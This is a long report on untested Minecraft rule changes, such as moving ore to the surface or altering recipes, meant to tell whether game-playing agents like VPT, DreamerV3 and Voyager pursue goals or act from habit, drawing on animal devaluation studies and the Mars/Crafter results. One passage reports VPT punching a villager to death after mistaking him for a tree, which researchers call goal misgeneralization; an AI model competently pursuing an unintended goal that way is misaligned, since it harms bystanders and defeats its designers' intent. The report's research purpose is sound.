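# Rule changes not yet tried in Minecraft that could tell goal pursuit from habit in game-playing agents

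## Habits, goals and the Minecraft agents to be tested

Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials from a world of cubic blocks and turn them into tools, buildings and other items. AI researchers have used it to test agents for about a decade, and much of their work has focused on getting an agent to obtain a diamond after starting with nothing. An experienced human player needs about 20 minutes to do this. Several artificial agents can now do it at least some of the time.

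At the start of a game, such an agent walks to the nearest tree, chops it, makes a pickaxe from the wood, and digs down into the stone. What this report calls the goal account says that the agent does these things because it expects them to bring about some outcome, such as having a diamond. The habit account says that the sight of a tree triggers chopping, wood in the inventory triggers crafting, and a pickaxe in the hand triggers digging. On this account, training strengthened each response because it had led to reward, and expectations about diamonds play no part in the choice. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in the ordinary game, so watching the agent for longer does not help to tell which is right.

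Telling goal pursuit from habit matters to a dispute in AI safety over whether training produces goal-directed agents by default. If rewarding a network for long chains of useful steps tends to give it an outcome to pursue, the network may keep pursuing that outcome competently in circumstances its developers did not foresee. If the same training tends to produce many responses triggered by particular situations, unfamiliar circumstances should more often lead to clumsy failure. A rule change, meaning an edit made after training to how the game works, might distinguish between the two accounts because the old responses would no longer have the same results.

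### How psychologists tell habit from goal-directed action

The distinction comes from experiments on animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects and wants the food, or because the lever has come to trigger pressing. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) described a way to tell which. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and also received a second kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then made one of the foods repellent by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free one. When the rats could press the lever again, now without receiving any food, those with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the others.

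The argument depends on the food tray being empty in the final test. If the lever had still delivered food, a rat could have pressed it, tasted the food and gradually learned to stop, which an animal acting from habit can also do. Without food, the test could not teach the rat that pressing now led to something unpleasant. To press less, the rat had to combine two facts it had learned on separate occasions: the lever brings this food, and this food is now disgusting. A pure habit contains no record of the outcome, so the illness would not weaken it. Some pressing remained after the treatment, and Adams and Dickinson speculated that it was habitual.

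Later work turned this logic into a definition. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013), a review of the field, describes goal-directed behaviour as resting on two links, one from an action to its outcome and one from the outcome to its current value. A habit uses neither and instead links a stimulus directly to a response. Making the food repellent, a procedure called outcome devaluation, tests the link from outcome to value. Experimenters test the link from action to outcome by delivering the food whether or not the animal presses. An animal that keeps track of what its actions achieve will then press less.

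The same animal can move from one form of control to the other. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Some mice spent two days on the final training schedule and others seven. After drinking their fill of the flavour they had worked for, the briefly trained mice pressed less, while the overtrained mice pressed about as much as they did after filling up on a different flavour. In another test, the drink arrived automatically every 20 seconds, but pressing the lever restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so received fewer drinks.

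Animal studies do not support a simple rule that extensive training produces habit, so an agent's millions of practice games do not establish that it acts from habit. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that rats' behavior appeared to become more goal-directed with training. Researchers are now more cautious about devaluation tests than they once were. Overtraining may also affect artificial networks differently from animals.

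Computer science makes a related distinction between model-free and model-based systems. A model-free system stores how well each action has tended to turn out in each situation, or simply how strongly to favour it, and acts on that stored preference when the situation comes up again. A model-based system stores how the world works, uses this to predict what each action would lead to, and picks the action with the best predicted result. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that model-free learning captures habit and model-based learning captures goal-directed action, as Mannella and colleagues recount.

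Suppose wooden pickaxes stop working on stone. A model-free agent will keep swinging at the stone until enough failures have weakened its preference. A model-based agent that learns of the change can work out at once that it needs another tool. These terms do not correspond exactly to habit and goal pursuit, because psychologists define habit by how an animal behaves in a test, whereas "model-free" describes how a system computes its choices. The difference matters for agents that use a model in training but not in play.

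### From a log to a diamond

Minecraft players need some items before they can get others, and they call this fixed order the technology tree. The standard route to a diamond is as follows.

| Item | Ingredients | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 4 planks | 1 log | Crafting |
| 4 sticks | 2 planks | Tool handles |
| Crafting table | 4 planks | Gives access to larger recipes, including all pickaxes |
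| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | Mines stone, which drops cobblestone |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | Mines iron ore |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestone | Smelts ore |
| Iron ingot | 1 iron ore, plus fuel | Crafting |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | Mines diamond ore |
| Diamond pickaxe | 3 diamonds, 2 sticks | The next step after the diamond |

Not counting fuel, a player who carries one crafting table along needs only three logs, 11 cobblestone and three iron ore to mine a diamond. There are few shortcuts. For example, a pickaxe of too low a grade will eventually break a block of ore, but the block yields nothing.

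The game advances 20 ticks per second, and agents that learn to play from pixels act once per tick, so twenty minutes of play takes 24,000 actions. Each new game generates a new world with biomes such as forest, plains, desert and swamp. The biome affects how soon an agent can take the first step, because a forest has trees nearby and an agent in a desert may have to walk a long way to find them.

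The agents also use different versions of the game. DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), played version 1.11.2. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) looked for videos of version 1.16 to train the agent VPT. Version 1.18, released in late 2021, lowered the floor of the world and rearranged the ores, so these agents learned to find diamonds in slightly different places from where a player would look today.

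### VPT and STEVE-1: learning from recordings of people

VPT was built to learn from the vast amount of Minecraft video on the web, but these videos do not record which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, paid people to play while software logged their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers the player's action from the frames before and after it. That network then labelled about 70,000 hours of web video. A second network learned from the labelled video to predict a player's next action from past frames alone, a method called behavioural cloning.

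The resulting agent imitated people in general and had no particular task. To make it seek a diamond pickaxe, the team first trained it further on videos of opening play and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays and training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward. The reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million games of ten minutes each. The agent earned milestone rewards for fifteen items, including the intermediate ones as well as the last. Each log was worth one eighth of a point, up to eight logs, while each diamond was worth eight thirds of a point, without limit. A penalty that faded over time discouraged the agent from drifting away from its imitation of people. When the researchers left this penalty out, the agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

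The finished VPT agent obtains an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, a diamond in almost 20% and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same aim and the same ten minutes managed 57%, 15% and 12%. The agent receives only the screen image, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, with no separate list of what it is carrying. Its memory covers the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

One agent has only six seconds of memory but can complete a task that takes it between three and ten minutes. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined the network's internals to explain this, and found that it draws mostly on the last few frames and a handful of earlier ones, such as the moment a block broke. The current screen may be enough to identify the next step, so that an agent with a stone pickaxe but no iron one looks for iron. That would fit the habit account. The researchers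 doubted that this was the full explanation, because the agent copes well when its items are in unusual slots or out of view. In any case, short memory does not rule out a goal. A lasting preference for diamonds could be stored in the network's weights, which do not fade after six seconds, though the agent would have to keep working out its progress from the screen.

Jucys and colleagues also put VPT into some odd situations, though they warn that the results are anecdotes. In one trial the agent started with an iron pickaxe, facing a tree and a block of diamond ore. Diamonds earn about 20 times as much as logs, but VPT normally begins with a tree. It chose the tree the first time and the ore the second. In another trial it started with enough logs for a crafting table. On the first attempt it picked the logs up in its inventory, dropped them and went off to find trees, which looks very much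 like a habit. This didn't happen again until more than 500 games later, and in most of those games the agent used the logs and continued the task. VPT draws its actions at random from a set of probabilities, so one or two games are weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

In their best-known case, the researchers fenced in a villager in brown clothes under some leaves. In roughly 30% of games, VPT punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking him for a tree trunk. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a new situation. Habit explains the behavior at least as easily. On that account, seeing something brown under something green triggers punching, which continues for about 20 blows although no wood appears.

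STEVE-1 is a version of VPT that takes instructions. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) cut recordings of play into segments and labelled each segment with a numerical summary of how it ended. They trained VPT to produce the actions that had led to that ending. A second network turns a written instruction into the same kind of summary. The agent reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks, but these tasks are short, and for longer ones someone has to give the agent a series of instructions.

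Without extra help, STEVE-1 often ignored its instruction and did what VPT would have done anyway. The remedy was to run the network twice at each step, with the instruction and without it, and to exaggerate the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + λ) × score with the instruction − λ × score without it

The network computes these scores for every possible action, and a larger λ gives the instruction more weight. The need for this correction suggests that VPT picked up strong tendencies from human play. An agent that follows instructions is not necessarily goal-directed in the psychologists' sense. The instruction may be just another stimulus, so that "get wood" and a tree together trigger chopping.

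### DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4: practising in imagination

DreamerV3 learned without human recordings. As it played, it trained a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next given the agent's actions. Two other networks, the actor and the critic, then trained on short sequences that the world model generated, each covering less than a second of play. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Training used about 1,400 hours of real play.

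This agent has more information than VPT. Along with a 64 by 64 pixel image, it receives a count of every item it holds, the most it has held of each item so far in the game, and its health, hunger and breath. It can craft with a single command, whereas VPT has to drag items around a menu. Its memory is a running summary that it updates at every step, with no fixed cut-off.

The agent earns a milestone reward of one point the first time in each game that it obtains each of 12 items: the diamond, the three pickaxes that lead up to it, the crafting table, the furnace, and six materials (logs, planks, sticks, cobblestone, iron ore and iron ingots). A diamond therefore earns no more than a log. The agent also gains or loses a hundredth of a point for each heart of health it gains or loses. All ten agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond at some point, but at the end of training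 they found one in only 0.4% of games.

The way training discounts future reward also bears on what such an agent could be pursuing. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) ahead counts for about 5% of its full value, and one 20 minutes ahead for practically nothing. The log and the next few items therefore strengthened the chopping of the first tree, and the diamond hardly did. VPT discounts less steeply, at 0.999 per step, but a diamond several minutes away still adds very little. If these agents pursue anything when they chop a tree, the next item is a more natural candidate than the diamond. The diamond is not ruled out, since a network may come to pursue something other than the discounted reward it was trained on, but anyone who explains the chopping by a goal has to specify which outcome they mean.

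DreamerV3's world model predicts consequences, but the agent does not use those predictions to compare options during play, so having the model does not settle whether it pursues goals. Hafner and colleagues state that it picks actions from the actor network "without lookahead planning". The world model still runs during play, because the actor takes the model's summary of the situation as input, but its role there is closer to perception and memory. The agent therefore learns in a model-based way and acts in something closer to a model-free way. Its imagined practice could have left it with ingrained habits, just as real practice did for the overtrained mice. However, a network with no separate planning step may still carry out something like planning within its layers, and only its behaviour or a close study of its internals could show whether it does.

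Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained its world model on 2,541 hours of the recordings made by OpenAI's paid players. The part of the network that chooses actions first learned to copy those players, then improved through reinforcement learning inside the world model. The world model is a fairly faithful copy of the game over short stretches. When human players tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, they completed 14, although inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time.

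During play, Dreamer 4 receives only the screen image, at 640 by 360 pixels, and its memory covers the last 9.6 seconds. In 1,000 one-hour games, it made a stone pickaxe in 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Before its practice in imagination, it made an iron pickaxe in 17% of games and never found a diamond.

In this evaluation, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of subgoals, beginning with ten logs, 20 planks and a crafting table and ending with diamonds, so it did not have to decide what to do next. The list already contained the order of the technology tree, whatever the network may have learned about it. This matters for any test of goals, because if someone changed a recipe and Dreamer 4 carried on as before, the list could be the reason.

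### Voyager and other language-model planners

In a language-model planner, a language model chooses the subgoals, and a controller, which may be a program or another network, turns them into movements and commands. The best-known example is *Voyager* (2023). Its language model proposes a task that suits the agent's surroundings and inventory, writes a short program to carry it out, and checks whether the task succeeded. If it failed, the model uses the error to try again. *Voyager* saves programs that work in a skill library for later use. The controller is Mineflayer, a scripting tool that lets a program operate a Minecraft character. *VoyagerVision* (2025) builds on this design and investigates what visual information adds.

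Planners of this kind can succeed far more often than agents that work from pixels. *Odyssey* (2024) reports that its agent, using a ready-made skill library, obtained a diamond in 21.7% of attempts within five minutes and 92.5% within ten. The comparison with Dreamer 4's 0.7% is weak evidence of which agent is more purposeful, because the library already contains working programs for the difficult steps.

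A planner states its goals in plain language, but this doesn't settle whether it pursues them. The language model was probably trained on many Minecraft guides and could be reproducing the usual order of steps without regard to what they achieve. The skill library is another possible source of habit, since a stored program repeats commands that worked before. But checking for success and retrying after a failure is what one would expect of a system that selects its actions for their results. A planner could thus be flexible in choosing subgoals and rigid in carrying them out, or the reverse, so a test has to record the two separately.

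VPT, STEVE-1, DreamerV3 and Voyager date from 2022 and 2023 and are outdated as measures of what AI can do, but they are still convenient to study. The weights of VPT and STEVE-1 are public, as is an implementation of DreamerV3, so an experimenter can run the same frozen policy (a network whose weights no longer change) hundreds of times under both the old and new rules. The language model inside a planner such as Voyager can be replaced, so a test of Voyager's design with a current model would examine a much more capable agent than the 2023 original.

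## What a changed rule can and cannot show

Suppose an experimenter changes Minecraft so that chopping trees yields nothing and cutting grass yields logs. An agent that learned the ordinary game is put in the changed one and keeps chopping trees. This looks like habit, since the agent continues even though chopping no longer produces wood. But an agent that wants wood and still believes it comes from trees would do the same. This second explanation, the outdated-belief goal account, predicts the same behavior as the habit account for as long as the agent keeps its old belief.

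### Why neither failure nor success settles the matter

Psychologists have a similar disagreement about people. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who went to his usual entrance to a building, met a barrier, and only then chose another way in. They attribute the mistake to habit. Researchers who think all behaviour serves goals say a leftover goal of using the old entrance overrode the new goal. Köster (2021), in *Are Action Slips Goal-Directed after All?*, proposed that such slips come from goal-directed processes that retrieve the wrong information about what leads to what. On that view, the professor wanted to get into the building and recalled a route that no longer worked.

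Poor perception or a short memory can also make an agent that pursues a goal fail. VPT receives a small image and has a short memory, so it might not recognise a log lying in the grass, or it might pick the log up and ten seconds later have no record of where it came from.

Success is ambiguous too, because a familiar cue may trigger an act that happens to be right under the new rule. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* shows habit both helping and hurting the same people. Participants learned to respond to signals of valuable outcomes, and the experimenters then changed the value of some outcomes. Participants wrongly responded more often for outcomes that had lost their value than for outcomes that had never had any. They also responded more reliably for outcomes that had stayed valuable than for outcomes that had just become valuable. They knew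 very well which signal went with which outcome, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the errors. If the experimenters had looked only at outcomes that stayed valuable, they could have mistaken habit for good judgement.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, steer through small mazes towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The model left the useless key alone in most runs, but the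 runs in which it didn't make fetching the key for a locked door weaker evidence of goal pursuit than it first appears.

### What a discriminating test needs

A test that can tell goal pursuit from habit needs a diagnostic measure, a competence check, one version in which the agent is told about the rule change and one in which it isn't, and a record of how behaviour changes with repeated exposure.

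The diagnostic measure is the recorded behaviour for which the accounts predict different values. The number of diamonds is a poor choice, because almost anything that goes wrong will lower it. In the altered game above, a better measure is how often the agent heads for a tree when it needs wood and can see both trees and grass. An agent acting from habit should do this about as often as in the ordinary game, while one that pursues wood and knows the new rule should go to the grass. Experimenters should choose the measure before running the test, so that they cannot afterwards pick whichever behaviour suits their view.

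A separate competence check tests whether the agent can do what the changed rule requires. An agent that never learned to cut grass will fail whatever its goal. In a similar check on people, reported in *General Habit Propensity Relates to the Sensation Seeking Subdomain of Impulsivity*, participants had to show that they knew which key press had earned which outcome before they took the test for habit. Tom Everitt and colleagues have proposed something similar for AI, which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. The experimenter measures an agent's capabilities in controlled settings, works out the best behaviour possible with those capabilities, and compares the agent's actual behaviour with that. The comparison gives an estimate of how readily the agent uses its abilities.

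The told version of a test is meant to remove the outdated belief. *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* describes such a test with people. At the start of each block, participants saw six possible outcomes for five seconds, with a cross over the two that would no longer earn points. Signals then appeared for one second each, and participants had to respond to some and hold back from others. The experimenters gave no feedback after responses, for the same reason Adams and Dickinson left the food tray empty. If someone understood the crosses and still responds to a signal for a crossed-out outcome, an outdated belief is a poor explanation.

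An experimenter can tell a language-model planner about a new rule by adding one sentence to its prompt. VPT and DreamerV3 have no input for such a sentence, and STEVE-1 takes instructions that name something to achieve, not facts about the game. For these agents, an experimenter might show the new rule at work on screen just before the choice, or briefly train the agent on the changed step alone and then test it from the start of the game. But a stated rule such as "Cutting grass yields logs" is close to an instruction to cut grass, and the agent may just be responding to the words. A better test would require the agent to infer something the sentence leaves out, such as that it should now head for a plain when it needs planks.

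If the agent is not told about the changed rule, a record of its behaviour over repeated exposure shows whether and how it finds out for itself. An agent with an outdated belief should change course once it has enough evidence, and it should change related acts at the same time. For example, once it learns that trees yield nothing, it should stop walking towards distant trees as well as chopping nearby ones. A habit should weaken more slowly, and separately for each act that fails. However, a frozen policy carries nothing over from one game to the next, so if VPT chops trees as often in its hundredth altered game as in its first, this is not evidence of habit. The record is more informative for planners that keep notes between games and for agents that continue to train.

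### Changing what an outcome is worth and changing what leads to what

An experimenter can make diamonds worthless, or keep their value the same and change how to get them. These changes test the two links that Mannella and colleagues describe, the first between an outcome and its value and the second between an action and its outcome. An agent may adjust to the first change but not the second.

This can happen if the agent stores long-run predictions. One way of doing so, the successor representation, lies between model-free and model-based systems. For each situation, it stores how much the agent expects to visit every other situation, with later visits counting for less. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it as follows:

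M(s, s′) = expected sum of γᵗ over the future steps at which the agent is in s′

Here s is the present situation, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and t is 0 for the next step, 1 for the one after, and so on. To work out how good its situation is, the agent multiplies each expected visit by the reward R available there and adds up the results:

V(s) = sum over all s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

In a simple example, a shaft leads from a miner's camp to a chamber that holds a diamond worth 10 points. The shaft itself is worth nothing. At the camp, the miner can enter the shaft or take a sure 5 points and end the game. With a discount of 0.9, the stored prediction for entering is one visit to the shaft, weighted 1, and one to the chamber, weighted 0.9. The value of entering is therefore 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is more than 5, so the miner enters.

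The experimenter next makes one of two changes and starts the miner in the shaft, so that it discovers the change without passing through the camp. In one version, the miner walks to the chamber and finds that the diamond is now worth only 1 point. In the other, the diamond keeps its value, but the miner finds that the shaft is now a dead end. The experimenter then puts the miner back at the camp.

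| What the miner stores | Value of entering after the diamond falls to 1 point | Value of entering after the shaft becomes a dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Past value of entering (model-free) | 9, so it enters | 9, so it enters |
| Long-run predictions (successor representation) | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it takes the 5 points | 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it enters |
| What each step leads to (model-based) | 0.9, so it takes the 5 points | 0, so it takes the 5 points |

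The miner with stored predictions responds correctly when the reward for diamond is lowered, because it combines the new reward with predictions that are still true. After the shaft becomes a dead end, it corrects its prediction for the shaft. But its prediction for the camp still includes the chamber, and it would have to start from the camp again to correct that. It therefore walks into the dead end as a purely habitual agent would, even though, unlike such an agent, it represents an outcome and responds to what the outcome is worth.

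People show some of this pattern. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) taught volunteers two sequences, one ending in a large reward and one in a small reward. They then swapped either the rewards or which ending followed which middle step, without showing the starting points again. When asked which start they preferred, people adjusted in both cases, but better when the rewards had changed. A second experiment tested whether people are simply slower to learn about routes than about rewards. This time, a new reward changed the best choice partway through the sequence. People had to learn only about rewards, but their old predictions about where they would end up were now wrong. They did about as badly as when the routes had changed. Carvalho and colleagues note that this points to a mixture of stored predictions and step-by-step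 planning.

For Minecraft agents, a test that makes diamonds worthless cannot replace one that changes a recipe, because an agent that passes the diamond test may still be unable to work out a new route. Failing the recipe test also doesn't rule out that the agent is acting for an outcome. Where along the route the agent learns of the change matters too. If it can replay the whole altered route from the beginning, its stored predictions will eventually adjust, and the test will no longer distinguish relying on those predictions from planning.

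### Mars: altered rules in a simpler game

Apart from experiments with altered recipes in Minecraft itself, the nearest existing work uses Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. An agent in Crafter gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive while completing 22 achievements. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of Crafter that can change three sets of rules. Changes to terrain affect where materials lie and which ground is safe, so trees may grow near sand and lava may be harmless. Changes to survival might make cows attack or zombies edible. Changes to task dependencies affect what actions yield and which tools they require. In one world, players can mine diamonds by hand and need two to make a table.

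The researchers used a search program to check that every achievement remained possible. They also asked skilled Crafter players to try the seven altered worlds chosen for the experiments. After five practice games there, the players earned rewards of 16 to 18. Each achievement counts for one point, and changes in health make small differences.

*Mars* reports two experiments with DreamerV3, both measured over 20 games. The main one trained a new agent in each altered world for a million steps. These agents had no old rules to unlearn, so their scores do not test transfer. The other, in an appendix, trained DreamerV3 in ordinary Crafter and then moved it to each altered world. The table gives the average rewards, along with those of a language-model agent that did not know the new rules.

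| World | DreamerV3 trained in that world | DreamerV3 trained in ordinary Crafter | Language-model agent (ReAct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.7 |
| Terrain | 9.3 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Survival | 8.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Task dependencies | 8.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Terrain and dependencies | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Survival and dependencies | 9.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
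| All three | 5.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The retrained agents provide a rough check on difficulty. When survival and dependencies were both altered, the agent trained in the altered world earned 9.6 and the one trained in ordinary Crafter earned 2.2, so the altered world was not too hard for an agent of this design. But these scores don't show whether the agent from ordinary Crafter already had the skills it needed, as a proper competence check would.

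Tang and colleagues conclude that DreamerV3 struggles to adapt quickly even to small differences. Their results support that but don't show why, because habit and an outdated belief would both lower the reward, and most of the worlds change several things at once. An experimenter could learn more by counting what the transferred agent does, such as how often it keeps hitting trees in a world where wood comes from somewhere else.

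The test of the language-model agent comes closer to comparing how an agent does when it is told the new rules and when it is not. The agent used ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action, with a January 2024 version of GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models. The researchers gave it a text description of the screen and warned it that some rules differed from Minecraft's, but didn't say how. In the world with altered survival rules and dependencies, it scored 1.3% without being told the rules and 9.2% when told them. The score is an average of success rates across the achievements, weighted towards the rarer ones.

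Much of the original failure therefore came from not knowing the rules. The agent also improved in ordinary Crafter when it was given that game's rules, from 8.0% to 11.6%, so some of the benefit did not come from replacing old beliefs. The gap between the two worlds shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 2.4, but by the simpler measure of reward it only about halved, from 6.2 to 3.0. These results come from nine games in a single altered world, and the remaining gap could reflect habit, weak reasoning, or a world that is harder for this agent even when it knows the rules.

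Wrong information had the opposite effect in one case. When the researchers gave the agent ordinary Crafter's rules in the world with altered dependencies, its reward fell from 5.0 to 1.8. We would expect this drop from an agent that acts on its beliefs about the rules, but it could also mean that reading about familiar steps made the model more likely to repeat them. The same information made little difference in most of the other worlds.

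Some of the agents' individual mistakes look more like habit. One planner noted that a table now required two diamonds, but then made a new plan to gather wood and place the table. Another agent, which used a simplified version of Voyager's skill library, once got wood by accidentally digging up grass, but the library saved the plan it had been trying to follow, which was to mine a tree. That agent's reward fell from 8.0 in ordinary Crafter to 1.5 in the world with altered dependencies, a much larger drop than ReAct's. The two mistakes are only examples and cannot show how often such mistakes occurred.

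Another failure in *Mars* matters for designing tests in which the agent isn't told that a rule has changed. In one world, an agent could mine a diamond block by hand and receive coal. The model assumed it needed an iron pickaxe and did not try, so it missed the evidence that would have corrected it. An outdated belief can persist through any number of games if the agent never encounters the changed rule.

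### Can behaviour reveal goals at all?

All of this assumes that there is a fact about whether an agent pursues a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal pursuit objectively. They start from a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming the agent is optimising for that goal. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse's aimless wandering looks the same as the best possible search. Rajcic and Søgaard regard such problems as technical and possibly fixable, for instance by measuring capabilities separately, as Everitt and colleagues do.

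They think the problem of specifying the goal is much harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and these possibilities can be divided forever. They argue that looking inside the agent doesn't help, because different systems can pursue the same goal in entirely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

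This conclusion weakens rule-change tests less than it may seem to. The tests compare specific accounts that predict different behaviour, and one account can predict better than another whether or not goals are objective properties. Specifying the goal is difficult, because it is unclear whether an agent chopping a tree is after a diamond or just the next item. But an experimenter can name the candidate goals and change something that matters to only one of them. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. The classifier used the weights of many different networks, and it is often easier to find information in the activity of a single network as it runs.

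Arghal and colleagues took this approach with GPT-OSS-20B, in what is perhaps the best reply to the objection. An observer who judges an agent by the best route through the real maze may be applying a standard the agent could not have used. So they also judged the agent by its own picture of the maze. They trained a small network, called a probe, to infer from the model's internal activity what the model took each square to contain. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It was imprecise about walls, but its best estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were less than two squares off on average.

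About 87% of the model's moves were optimal in the real maze, and 82.5% on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, an average of 57.9% were correct on the decoded map. The researchers infer that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. In Minecraft, a similar method might show whether an agent that keeps chopping empty trees still represents them as a source of wood.

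The 57.9% should be treated with some caution. With only four possible moves, and often more than one of them optimal, even a badly mistaken map would make some errors look sensible by luck. It is also unclear whether the model uses the map that the probe found. The researchers did not change the model's choices when they altered activity in a single layer at the points in the text they had been reading from. They succeeded only by altering all the layers at once, at other points.

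However, their behavioural tests give some support to goal pursuit. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance. This is evidence against responses tied to one layout, but the model could still be relying on more general navigation habits.

In a preliminary investigation of a small agent trained on Craftax, a more complex relative of Crafter, probes could predict from the agent's internal activity which item it would gather or craft next. Probes given only the game's current state did about as well, so the prediction was no evidence of an internal goal. The investigator also retrained copies of the agent to do particular things, such as hunting cows or making torches, and transferred the most-changed weights back to the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of its roughly five million weights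 was enough to make the original do these things as well as the retrained copies.

The investigator tentatively interpreted the agent as having reflexes specific to each goal, but no general ability to reason towards any goal it was given. Such an agent would fall between the habit and goal accounts. It might switch to different responses when its goal changed, but still repeat the old steps when a recipe changed.

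## Moving the ores

An agent that has just made a stone pickaxe needs iron next, and in ordinary Minecraft most of the iron lies underground. An experimenter could move the iron ore to the surface without changing how it looks. If the agent has a habit of digging down at this stage, it should dig even though the iron is in plain view. If it is pursuing iron and recognises the ore, it should walk over and mine it. The test also works with diamond ore if the agent starts with an iron pickaxe.

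Nobody appears to have published this test on Minecraft agents as of December 2026. *BAR* (2025) placed square rings of ore underground around its agent's starting point, but only so that a correct plan would not fail for lack of ore. Jucys and colleagues put diamond ore in front of VPT, but they offered a tree as the alternative rather than digging.

### Changing where ore appears

Minecraft places ore when it generates a world. In recent versions of the Java edition, which these agents play, anyone can change the rules for placing ore by editing text files in a bundle called a data pack. According to the wiki pages *Configured feature* and *Placed feature*, a configured feature file specifies what to generate, such as a vein of iron ore, and a placed feature file specifies where to try to put it.

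xenondevs' *Placed feature* reproduces the standard rule for large veins of diamond ore. On average, one attempt in nine goes ahead. The game picks a random horizontal position, then a height from a triangular distribution that runs from 80 blocks below the bottom of the world to 80 blocks above it. The bottom is at height −64, so these veins are most common there and run out at height 16. An experimenter can move the diamonds to another layer by changing the two limits.

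Putting ore on the surface takes more work, because the ore has to follow the height of the terrain and replace grass or dirt as well as rock. The files for Minecraft's separate Bedrock edition have rules for both. Microsoft's *Features Documentation* describes an ore rule with an optional list of the blocks that ore may replace, and Microsoft also lists a rule that moves an object to the nearest floor or ceiling.

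How an experimenter can move the ores depends on the version of the game. Mojang, the game's developer, used a data pack to preview new ore positions in May 2021, with *Minecraft Java Edition Snapshot 21w18a*. Since version 1.18, a tool supplied with the game has exported reference files for all of world generation, which an experimenter can copy and edit. But DreamerV3 plays version 1.11.2, which is older than data packs. For that agent, the experimenter could generate ordinary worlds, swap the blocks with the game's "fill" command, as *BAR* did, and save the results. Saved worlds would also give every agent the same terrain.

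The ore should move up, not down, because an agent that digs out of habit would eventually run into deeper ore anyway. The change is mild, since it leaves every recipe and tool as it was. Tang and colleagues considered terrain changes the simplest of those they made in *Mars*.

### Whether version 1.18 already provides the test

Minecraft's own developers moved the ores in version 1.18, released on November 30, 2021, according to PC Gamer's *Minecraft 1.18 update*. VPT learned mainly from videos of version 1.16, so running it in 1.18 might look like a ready-made version of the experiment.

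It is a poor substitute, mainly because digging still works. Mojang's *Minecraft Java Edition 1.18* says diamond ore appears below height 16 and becomes more common further down. The upper limit was the same before the update, but the world then ended at about height 0 and now continues to −64. GameSpot's *Everything in the Minecraft 1.18 Caves and Cliffs Part 2 Update* gives −58 as the best height. An agent that digs towards the bottom of the world would still be heading for diamonds. Iron now also appears above height 80 and becomes more common higher up, but there is still plenty underground, with a peak at height 16.

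The update also changed too much else. From height 8 downwards, a darker rock called deepslate gradually replaces stone. Deepslate takes longer to mine, and ore in it looks different. There are also new kinds of cave. If VPT found fewer diamonds in 1.18, that might be because it failed to recognise the ore or ran out of time.

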